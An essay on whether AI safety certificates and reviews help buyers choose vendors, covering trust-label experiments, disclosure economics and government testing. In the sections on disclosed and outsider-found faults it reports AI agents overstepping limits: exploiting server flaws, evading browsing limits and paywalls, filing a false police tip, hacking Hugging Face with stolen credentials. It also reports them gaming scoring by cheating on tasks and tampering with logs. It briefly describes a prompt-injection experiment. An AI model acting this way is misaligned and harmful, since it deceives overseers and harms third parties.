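The law may slow the change down. Singh's case for urgency rests on the EU AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, Anda Bologa writes that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding of these rules until 2027 and 2028. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies also published the first European standard designed to help companies comply with the act. Once the European Commission formally recognises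 it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the act's relevant requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such legal protection. Bologa expects companies to adopt both, but a buyer worried mainly about the regulator might reasonably prefer the European standard.

### Who holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates comparable to those for older standards. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers 16 management standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, more than twice the 2017 number. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026), by the compliance firm Bright Defense, found no verified global adoption rate. Singh's estimate of just over 350 holders draws on press releases and figures from certifiers. The consulting firm BCG announced in January 2026 that it was among the first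 100 organisations certified, so either the number grew very quickly that spring or one of the two counts is wrong. Even on Singh's higher estimate, there were more than 270 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for every holder of the AI standard.

The few hundred holders include most of the best-known sellers of AI to businesses:

| Company | Announced or listed | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | November 25, 2024 | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
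| Anthropic | January 13, 2025 | Its AI management system |
| Snowflake | June 12, 2025 | Not stated in the summary of its announcement |
| Salesforce | Documents dated October 1, 2025 | Not stated in the summary of its documents |
| ServiceNow | December 18, 2025 | ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools |
| Microsoft | By September 2026 | Several services, including GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot |
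| OpenAI | By September 2026 | Consumer and business products and models |
| Google Cloud, IBM | By late 2026 | Parts of Google's AI operations; IBM's coverage not stated |

Kido and Ohtsubo's model of the card market would predict fewer well-known companies among the certificate holders. These companies may have the certificate because purchasing rules apply to every vendor, or because the price of an audit hardly matters to a company with thousands of customers. Either way, the certificate doesn't help a buyer choose between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because all three have it. It could still help the hospital compare two small vendors of billing agents if only one has it.

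### Experiments on certification labels

Researchers can test the effect of a label by adding it to an AI product and holding everything else constant. The studies so far have recruited members of the public, not purchasing managers, so they are better evidence of how people react to a label than of how a hospital buys software.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, from three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that uses AI to screen applications. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated their intention to use such systems 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised the rating by 2.2 points, and a label that listed the principles behind it raised it by 2.5. In the third, with 846 people recruited to represent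 the British population, the detailed label raised it by only a little over half a point. The third result is probably the best guide to the public at large, because the first two groups were mostly young people living in Germany, and the first had been recruited through social media and direct messages.

In the third experiment, people who had just seen a labelled AI also trusted an unlabelled one less and were less inclined to use it. The commercial case for review depends on buyers being suspicious of vendors that don't mention one, and buyers in earlier laboratory games often weren't. But de Almeida and colleagues told participants outright that the second system had not received a label. Vendors' websites don't disclose this, so a hospital has to notice the gap itself, and a question in its vendor questionnaire can help it do so.

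The participants were also in the position of job applicants, who might be harmed by screening software that the employer chooses and buys. So the experiment measures whether a label reassures third parties, and an employer would pay for that reassurance only if nervous applicants caused it some loss.

Other studies have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals for AI systems generally made no difference to trust, except among people who already trusted the issuing institution. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing up to €100,000 of inherited money through an online adviser. Those offered an automated adviser with no certificate entrusted it with €51,673 on average, while those offered one certified by TÜV, a German inspection company best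 known for checking cars, entrusted it with €54,454. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the answers varied so widely, with about 130 people in each group, that the study could have missed a real effect of several thousand euros.

The wording of the labels may account for part of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in their third experiment that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that the adviser met standards for its work and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure it functioned correctly. The second description is much closer to what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes. If an accurate description takes away most of a label's appeal, some of the label's value to vendors comes from buyers who think it means more than it does.

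What the certifier examined also seems to matter. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) asked 203 Germans to compare certificates that differed in several features at once, to estimate how much each one mattered. The certifier's identity mattered most, and self-certification had a negligible effect. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the development process or the management system. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the management system worked best. By that measure, a hospital that has heard of AIUC should find a product test such as AIUC-1's more convincing than ISO/IEC 42001.

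### When people pay with their own money

All of these participants rated their trust or spent imaginary money. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used small real payments instead. Its 610 participants could let an AI personalise a basket of products, which raised their earnings but exposed their data to a possible leak. If the data leaked, an automated seller would offer them a worse deal. Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee a safe system in a second round. The price was set at random and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label, so people did best by bidding exactly what it was worth to them.

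The label was worth at most 15 coins, or 30 cents, and the average bid was close to that. People who had used the AI in the first round bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 for those who hadn't. Theory predicts the opposite, because someone who would use the AI anyway gains only protection from a leak, while someone who would otherwise avoid it also gains the benefit of using it. Among people whose data was at stake, those who learned that a leak had occurred raised their bids by about 3 coins. If companies react the same way, leaks will raise demand for review only when customers find out about them.

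The experiment also suggests that a review could help a vendor even if its score is imperfect. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, the threat to their data did not deter them, and about half used the AI. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 42% used it if the leak would expose their recorded preferences and 34% if it would expose their age, gender and income, compared with 56% of a group that faced the same odds of an ordinary surcharge with no leak. A vendor that published a measured failure rate might therefore win some customers who are put off by not knowing the exact risk.

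These bids are an upper limit on what a real label would earn. The experimental label was always right and everybody believed it, the loss followed within minutes, and its size was easy to calculate. No certificate for an AI agent comes close to meeting any of these conditions. Erlei and colleagues also cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for a more private option. People often do less to protect their privacy than their stated concern would suggest, which researchers call the privacy paradox.

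Better information may also change which AI people choose without making them use AI more. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants doing three kinds of task could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had one score for accuracy and another for data quality. Seeing only the accuracy score helped people avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but did not increase how often they used AI. When people could see both scores, they avoided the poor systems but still delegated only 58% of decisions to AIs that were right 90% of the time, and they lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. If companies behave similarly, a vendor with a good certificate would take sales from uncertified vendors but win over few buyers who distrust AI altogether.

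A label's influence may also fade once people have used the system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, they gave certified systems an average trust score of 3.53 and uncertified ones 3.19. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. The hospital can see billing mistakes but not most leaks, so the certificate might keep influencing its opinion of the leak risk for years, whether or not that influence was justified.

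### Why sales growth proves little

Sales figures would be better evidence than any of these experiments if researchers could isolate the certificate's effect. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and its revenue grew severalfold that year. But it also released stronger models and a very popular programming tool, Claude Code, so nobody could tell from total revenue how many customers came because of the certificate, and the number might be close to zero.

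Suppose the hospital's first vendor gets certified in January and sells 60% more by December, while an uncertified rival grows by 20%. The certificate may not explain the whole 40-point gap, because the first vendor also switched to a better model in March and cut its price in June. Comparing that vendor's customers with each other gives a better estimate. If sales rose by 65% among customers whose rules mention the certificate and by 55% among the rest, the better model and lower price probably explain most of the growth, and the certificate explains about 10 points of it in the first group. Even that estimate is too high if the first group is mainly large companies whose spending on AI was already rising faster.

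Orloff suggests that vendors count the recent deals in which customers raised questions about AI and check how many they won. This is sensible, and a vendor could do it in an afternoon, but the reasons customers give for a rejection are not very reliable. A purchasing manager who found the product too expensive may blame the missing certificate instead, because mentioning the price could invite negotiation. A vendor could get a more reliable answer by mentioning its certificate in a random half of its sales pitches and comparing the results, as companies routinely do with advertisements.

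Vendors' concessions in negotiations give some indication of what buyers value. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that audits help purchasers by verifying vendors' claims, but also note that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's losses from certain claims. It works like the warranty discussed earlier, and costs a vendor far more than a certificate if such claims arise. Buyers who insist on one are evidently worried about harm, but they have asked for compensation rather than a prior inspection.

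### Whose harm buyers ask about, and whether they read the answers

Indemnities protect the customer, and most of what buyers ask for seems to have the same purpose. The federal memo protects the agencies' own data. Singh describes buyers as passing their legal obligations on to their vendors, and sums up their aim as "transferable liability". No customer in Singh's or Orloff's account asks whether a model might help a stranger attack somebody else. The public may start with similar worries. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels could ease concerns about privacy and data protection but were less effective at easing concerns about how well a model performs.

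Buyers ask vendors about some harms to third parties because of their own legal duties. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants in Europe will have duties towards them, so it has a reason to ask its vendor about unfair rejections. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a buyer that demands the certificate for its own protection also requires the vendor to make that assessment. Neither legal duties nor certification does much about harm to people with no legal claim on the buyer.

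Several signs suggest that many buyers only check that a document exists, though how closely they read it is harder to establish. In Singh's story, the obstacle is an empty spreadsheet cell, which the vendor could have filled with a certificate of any scope. A prospect who accepts "on our roadmap" as an answer cannot have read an audit report, because there isn't one yet. In Wischnewski and colleagues' study, people most wanted the seal for a verified system, although they understood it less well than the other seals.

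Vendors normally don't share the audit report behind an ISO certification, but a buyer can still check the certificate's scope. The certificate that AWS announced in 2024 covered four named services, so a purchasing department that recorded only "AWS: certified" could have bought a service that wasn't covered.

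## When being reviewed damages a vendor's reputation

Submitting to review can leave a vendor worse off than if it had never applied. It may fail, and buyers may hear about the failure. Even if it passes, one embarrassing finding may reach the news. Years later, a litigant or regulator may use the reviewer's report as proof that the vendor knew about a fault. The worked example left out these harms because failures stayed secret and the vendor's only expenses were fees and staff time.

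### A fair bet, minus the fee

Take the worked example again, with the stronger test and 40% of agents safe. This time no vendor knows whether its own agent is safe, every vendor applies and the reviewer publishes every result. The 54% of agents that pass sell for 80 (that is, $80,000 a year), since two-thirds of them are safe. The 46% that fail sell for 45.2, since fewer than one in ten of those are safe. A vendor that applies can therefore expect

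0.54 × 80 + 0.46 × 45.2 = 64,

which is exactly the price when there are no reviews. The match isn't a coincidence. If buyers reason correctly, whatever the vendors that pass gain has to come from the vendors that fail. So for a vendor that doesn't know its own quality, public review is a fair bet minus the cost of the review. A vendor that knows its agent is safe can expect 76.5, and one that knows its agent is unsafe can expect 55.7.

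The bet becomes a losing one if buyers overreact to bad news. If they treat every failed agent as certainly unsafe and pay 40 for it, the average falls to 61.6. If half of the hospitals refuse to consider a vendor that has failed and the other half pay 45.2, the average falls to 53.6. Refusing is a natural choice for a purchasing manager, who is unlikely to get into trouble for avoiding a vendor that failed a safety review.

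How much a review can hurt a vendor depends largely on what buyers thought of it beforehand. Suppose all agents sell for the same price, and hospitals buy from any vendor they consider at least 35% likely to be safe. Without reviews, every vendor qualifies. With public reviews, the 46% that fail lose all their sales, and the rest gain nothing. If hospitals insisted on 60% instead, no vendor would qualify without a review, and 54% would qualify with one. An established vendor that customers already accept therefore has the most to lose from a review, while a startup that nobody will consider risks little more than the fee.

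*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) calls a seller "information averse" if it would rather leave buyers with a vague good impression than have them learn the truth. The established vendor is information averse, and the startup is "information loving". A vendor is "information neutral" if its price rises in a straight line with buyers' estimate of its safety, as in the fair bet.

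Shapiro and Vu point out that when buyers judge by average quality, certification lowers a monopolist's profit but raises the profits of two rivals. A monopolist has to pay the review fee, but on average it can charge only the same price as it could without a review. Two vendors that look identical undercut each other until neither earns anything. If both take the public review, their results differ about half the time, and the one that passed can then charge 34.8 more than the other. Each can therefore expect to earn about 8.6 before the fee.

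A vendor that passes review can still lose customers who compare its known faults with a rival's unknown ones. Suppose a typical billing agent has ten serious faults, each of which costs a hospital $2,000 a year. A reviewer finds six in the first vendor's agent, and the vendor repairs four. Six faults remain, two that the reviewer reported and four that the reviewer missed. The second vendor's agent has never been reviewed and probably has all ten. A careful buyer would pay $8,000 more for the first agent. A buyer who counts only reported faults would deduct $4,000 from the first vendor's price and nothing from the second's, and would probably buy the worse agent. People in laboratory experiments often made the same mistake of not treating silence as bad news.

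### Why certifiers conceal rejections

A hospital can usually find out whether a vendor holds an ISO certificate, but not whether the vendor applied for one and failed. Farhi and colleagues note that scientific journals, organic food certifiers and bond-rating agencies don't usually reveal rejections either. A company that disliked a proposed bond rating could sometimes pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the agency might then never publish it.

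They attribute this to sellers, who choose the certifier in most of these markets and don't want to advertise a rejection. American college entrance tests were long an exception and reported a student's earlier attempts, probably because colleges decide which tests count. In 2009 the organisation behind the SAT began letting students withhold some scores, as the rival ACT already did, and critics asked whether it was worried about losing customers.

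Farhi and colleagues model a market in which certifiers keep rejections secret. Products are good, mediocre or dreadful, and at first nobody, including the seller, knows which. A demanding certifier passes only good products, while a basic certifier also passes mediocre ones. Buyers won't buy a product that has neither certificate. A seller can go straight to the basic certifier, or it can try the demanding one first and go to the basic one if rejected, which delays the sale.

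Suppose that, leaving aside the dreadful ones, 40% of agents are good and sell for 100, the rest are mediocre and sell for 40, and the delay from stepping down costs a vendor a fifth of its income. If every vendor goes straight to the basic certifier, each receives the average price of 64. But any one vendor can do better by trying the demanding certifier first. It has a 40% chance of receiving 100. Otherwise it steps down and, because buyers don't know about the rejection, receives four-fifths of 64. Its average income is then 70.7.

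Every vendor can make this calculation, so they all try the demanding certifier first. Buyers then realise that any vendor with only a basic certificate must have failed the harder test, and they pay those vendors 40. Vendors now receive 59.2 on average, less than the 64 they received when nobody tried the demanding certifier. A vendor can't avoid this by going straight to the basic certifier, because buyers would assume that it had also failed the harder test and would pay it 40.

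Suppose a law forces the demanding certifier to publish its rejections. A vendor that applies and is rejected will sell for 40 regardless of what other vendors do, so applying is worth 59.2. Going straight to the basic certifier is worth 64, so all the vendors do that. In the model, such a law never makes sellers worse off and sometimes makes them better off, even though each of them would prefer secrecy.

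When vendors could hide their rejections, buyers could tell good agents from mediocre ones by which certificate they held. Once a law requiring disclosure deters vendors from applying to the demanding certifier, every agent has the same basic certificate and buyers can no longer tell them apart. Whether buyers also lose money depends on how sellers set prices. In the version of Farhi and colleagues' model where sellers can invest in quality, the law can also reduce that investment, because a good product no longer earns more than a mediocre one.

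A demanding certifier with few rivals has its own reason to keep rejections secret. If rejections are secret, buyers may suspect that a vendor with only a basic certificate failed a harder review, and vendors will pay more for a chance at the harder certificate while that suspicion lasts.

The model fits AI only loosely. It assumes that certifiers never make mistakes and that buyers reason perfectly, and Farhi and colleagues say that the case for transparency is stronger when buyers are naive. AI certificates also don't form a single ranking, because they examine different things. Still, a hospital would be unable to distinguish a vendor that failed AIUC-1's attacks and then obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from one that had only ever wanted the ISO certificate.

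In the model, vendors can also avoid suspicion by buying a full grade instead of a pass-or-fail certificate. If grading cost nothing extra, they would choose pass-or-fail only if they feared a bad grade more than they valued a good one. The main AI certificates are pass-or-fail, which is consistent with that fear. But grading an agent fairly is also difficult, so fear may not be the main reason.

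### Faults that companies disclosed themselves

Because certifiers conceal most failures, a leading AI developer has more to fear from individual findings than from failing certification. The deepest tests of its models have no pass mark, so a newspaper can report the most alarming result without having to mention an overall pass.

Some of the findings that reached the news in 2026 came from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described cases in which Claude models had misbehaved on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.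 Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

The next day, Engadget published Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages in July when it came across a police page about an unsolved killing. Its instructions forbade creating accounts and buying things but didn't mention submitting forms. It submitted a tip through a form, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police department flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits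 a false tip* (2026) included the police's reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

The tip did almost no measurable damage, but the story was easy to understand and upsetting. A more serious fault that takes three paragraphs to explain might well have attracted less attention. Publicity is therefore an unreliable guide to severity, and a vendor can't predict how much a finding will damage its reputation from the harm the fault caused.

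A hospital could still learn from these cases, because a model that gets around a paywall might also get around a limit on which patients' records it may open. But the hospital couldn't conclude from them that Claude does such things more often than competing models, since other developers may not have looked as hard or may have published less.

These findings came from Anthropic's own checks, so they are evidence about how much candour harms a vendor's reputation rather than how much external review does. Anthropic decided what to include, chose the date and withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. It could also describe how serious the cases were before anyone else did. A vendor has less control when somebody else writes the report.

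### Faults that outsiders found

The UK's AISI published one such report on August 4, 2026, about the test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push harmful code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release, so the rate of 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of what a customer would experience. Anthropic published its detailed assessment on October 23, more than eleven weeks after AISI's report. Until then, readers had less information from Anthropic for judging what the finding implied about the model.

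OpenAI provides the clearest comparison between a company's account of an incident and an outsider's. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes agents coordinating the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the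 cheats, including by tampering with logs.

OpenAI published its own technical report the same week. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and lacked self-reflection, especially about safety culture. METR's report shocked him. He is only one blogger, and he follows AI risk far more closely than most customers, such as hospitals, so his reaction is weak evidence of theirs. But both reports covered the same incident, so his reactions differed because of what each report revealed and how. Inviting METR in probably made the incident look worse than OpenAI's report alone would have, at least to people who read such reports.

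### The dismissals at OpenAI

Contact with an outside reviewer can also cause trouble inside the company. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

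ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told the reason was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

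OpenAI gave no further details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell whether the dispute was about confidential material, candour with an evaluator, or both. Neither account shows that OpenAI fired anyone because METR's findings were unwelcome. But a company that lets in a reviewer has to decide what its staff may share, and a dispute over that decision can itself become news. The researchers also fear that the dismissals have discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely. If they are right, later reviewers will learn less, and a favourable review of OpenAI will be weaker evidence than before.

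### Whether customers left

There seem to be no published figures on how many customers Anthropic or OpenAI lost after these episodes, and the Associated Press story includes none. The lack of figures is only weak evidence that nobody left, because a small loss would be hard to detect even in a company's private sales data. If a vendor has 1,000 business customers, it might ordinarily lose about 50, or 5%, in a quarter, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by seven. If a bad headline drives away an extra 1%, the vendor loses ten more customers, each worth $100,000 a year, but its quarterly figures will barely look unusual.

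A vendor could get a better estimate by comparing customers whose contracts came up for renewal in the month before the news with those whose contracts came up the month after. The two groups should otherwise be similar, unless the vendor released a new model or changed its prices between them. It could also look separately at the customers most likely to care. Government agencies, for instance, might react more strongly than retailers to a report of misbehaviour on government websites.

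Without such data, it is reasonable to conclude that embarrassing findings took up some of these companies' management time and lost them some goodwill and an unknown amount of revenue. The companies' size probably protected them. A hospital that has built its billing system around a leading model can't easily switch after an embarrassing finding, but it can easily drop a startup from a shortlist.

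### Findings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

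The suit shows that plaintiffs will quote a company's acknowledgement of danger against it, but those warnings came from executives, so it is not an example of external review getting a vendor sued. A reviewer's report could be more useful to plaintiffs than a general warning, because it may name a specific fault in a product and when the vendor learned of it.

A court can order a vendor to hand over such a report even if it is confidential. After the 2019 breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, largely because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. A routine safety review would be even harder to portray as legal advice. Regulators can also use such reports to check a vendor's advertising. A vendor that calls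 its agent secure while holding a report to the contrary is easier to accuse of deception than a vendor that was never reviewed.

How much this matters depends on whether the vendor can repair what the reviewer finds. Suppose a fault has a 2% chance of causing a serious leak each year. A court would award $1 million if the vendor hadn't known about the fault, and $3 million if records showed that it knew and did nothing. Repairing the fault costs $15,000 a year.

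| What the vendor does | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Has no review and doesn't know about the fault | $20,000 |
| Learns of the fault and repairs it | $15,000 |
| Learns of the fault and leaves it | $60,000 |

The record hurts a vendor that ignores what it learns, as the hospital would presumably want. But if the repair cost $100,000 or was impossible, the vendor would be $40,000 a year worse off because it had been told. This is a realistic worry for AI agents, because vendors can make prompt injection less likely to succeed but can't promise to prevent it. Such a vendor can still limit its exposure by warning the hospital or by reducing what the agent may do without a person's approval, both of which also help the hospital.

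Avoiding review isn't a reliable legal defence either. A court may find that a careful vendor would have tested its agent, particularly if most competitors did. So if a review becomes an entry requirement, skipping it will be riskier in court as well as in the market. But few AI vendors hold the newer certificates today, so a lawyer may be right to advise a client not to create the record.

### Certificates as protection after an incident

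Despite these drawbacks, review may give a vendor some protection when something goes wrong. A customer who knows that outsiders had checked the vendor may see a leak as bad luck instead of suspecting negligence.

*The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* reports an online experiment in which 202 participants reacted as investors to a company's data breach. They reacted less negatively if the company held an ISO 27001 certificate from an independent certifier, though the effect may have been weaker if the certifier was connected to the firm that audited the company's accounts. A good record of corporate social responsibility (CSR) also softened the reaction, but having both the record and the certificate didn't necessarily help more than having either one.

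If customers respond in the same way, a certificate will protect an unknown startup more than a company they already admire. A vendor may also get less protection than it expects if its security reviewer is linked to its financial auditor. But these participants were imagining an investment, and an investor mostly loses money in a breach, while a customer such as a hospital has to explain it to patients. The evidence from real investors is also less encouraging. Shoraka found that certified and uncertified companies fared no differently on the stock market after a breach.

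The experiment also tested a certificate, which is good news about a company rather than an admission of faults. There is less evidence that admitting faults earns trust. Erlei and colleagues found that people prefer a known risk of a leak to an uncertain one. This preference helps a vendor that discloses its faults only if buyers suspect that rivals who disclose nothing have similar or worse ones. If buyers assume that a rival with no published failure rate has no failures, the vendor that published its rate loses the sale.

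The protection a certificate gives after an incident is also worth most to the vendors that have the most incidents. Suppose a leak costs an uncertified vendor $2 million in lost business and a certified vendor half that. At the leak rates assumed earlier, 5% a year for a careless vendor and 1% for a careful one, the protection is worth $50,000 a year to the careless vendor and $10,000 to the careful one. If a certificate cost $30,000 a year and had no other benefit, only the careless vendor would buy it. A buyer should therefore check whether a certificate was hard to get before forgiving a certified vendor for a leak.

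## Whether government testing tells buyers anything

A hospital can estimate how hard a certificate was to get by reading the standard. It usually can't judge a government test this way, because officials keep many of their methods and results secret. This is unfortunate, because the vendor doesn't pay government testers, so they have less reason to please it.

### Four messages from a government

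A government can tell buyers four different things about an AI vendor, and a salesperson can easily blur them together.

| Message | Example | What a buyer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor took part | A testing agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Officials had a chance to find problems |
| The model met a threshold | Rare so far | The model cleared that bar, for the risks tested |
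| A published assessment | Reports on named models by the UK's AISI | How the model performed under the stated conditions |
| The vendor may sell to the state | Approval of a cloud service for federal agencies | The vendor met the state's purchasing rules |

Thresholds are rare partly because testers don't want buyers to misread them. AISI has said since its early days that its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as safe. A model can also pass because it lacks the ability being tested. Suppose officials check whether two models will help someone make a chemical weapon. The first could help but refuses, while the second is too weak to be of any use. Both pass, and a buyer who concludes that both have good safeguards is wrong about the second.

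Officials who approve vendors for government sales are acting as customers, so their concerns are closer to the hospital's. FedRAMP, the main federal approval scheme for cloud services, requires vendors to show that they can protect agencies' data, and anyone can look up the approved services. But FedRAMP was designed for cloud security and mostly doesn't examine how a model behaves. Purchasing rules can also serve aims unrelated to safety. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, mentions a July 2025 order that stops the federal government from using models with ideological biases or social agendas. A vendor could lose a federal sale under that order even if its agent had never leaked a record.

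### How the American arrangements developed

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In January 2025 it published an experiment that bears directly on the hospital's problem. Its staff planted malicious instructions in material that an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, which the staff developed with British colleagues, worked 81%. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent fairly robust.

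In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, evaluate AI that agencies might buy. This could be the most useful American arrangement for private buyers, because agencies share their concerns about leaked records and AI agents that follow strangers' instructions. It will help the hospital only if the government publishes its findings.

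In May 2026, CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It has published only a small share of these evaluations.

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that provided for a voluntary framework under which the government can get up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an automated summary in a database of AI laws, says the order also provides for developing classified benchmarks for AI models. The public still hadn't seen the framework by September 9, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that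 gives the government priority access.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

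1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
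4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord adds no government testing, since a private firm does the external review. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

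The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer, and each company "will aim to" have it meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

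The signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the layers requires the company to show customers the report. The December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. On January 1, a hospital may therefore know that OpenAI has an auditor but not how the auditor assesses the company.

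Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sensibly advises executives to ask who the assessor is, whether they are competent, which safeguards the assessment covered and what it left out. Desai runs the audit firm Schellman and so has services to sell, but is right that the accord never defines who qualifies as an auditor. Buyers may therefore learn little even from the fact that a vendor has an auditor.

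### When the results stay secret

In the earlier example of a public review, agents that passed sold for $80,000 a year and those that failed sold for $45,200. Suppose a government runs the same test on every vendor but tells only the vendors their results. Because every vendor is tested, taking part doesn't help buyers tell safe agents from unsafe ones, and they pay $64,000 for every agent. A vendor that passed gets $16,000 less than it would if the results were public, and one that failed gets $18,800 more. The quality of the testing doesn't affect these prices, so buyers would still pay $64,000 even if officials caught every unsafe agent.

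A vendor that did well could announce its result, and buyers might then treat other vendors' silence as bad news. Government secrecy makes that silence harder to interpret, because a vendor that doesn't disclose its result can say the tests were classified, and buyers can't tell whether it is forbidden to disclose or chooses not to. This is similar to Dye's explanation of why unraveling fails, in which sellers with bad news can hide among sellers with no news, except that here they can hide among sellers who aren't allowed to share their news.

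In its December 3 statement, for example, the White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries of weaknesses in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right, but a hospital that encrypts its patients' records can't see the evidence and has to take it on trust. The hospital also learns nothing about which vendor handles such discoveries more carefully.

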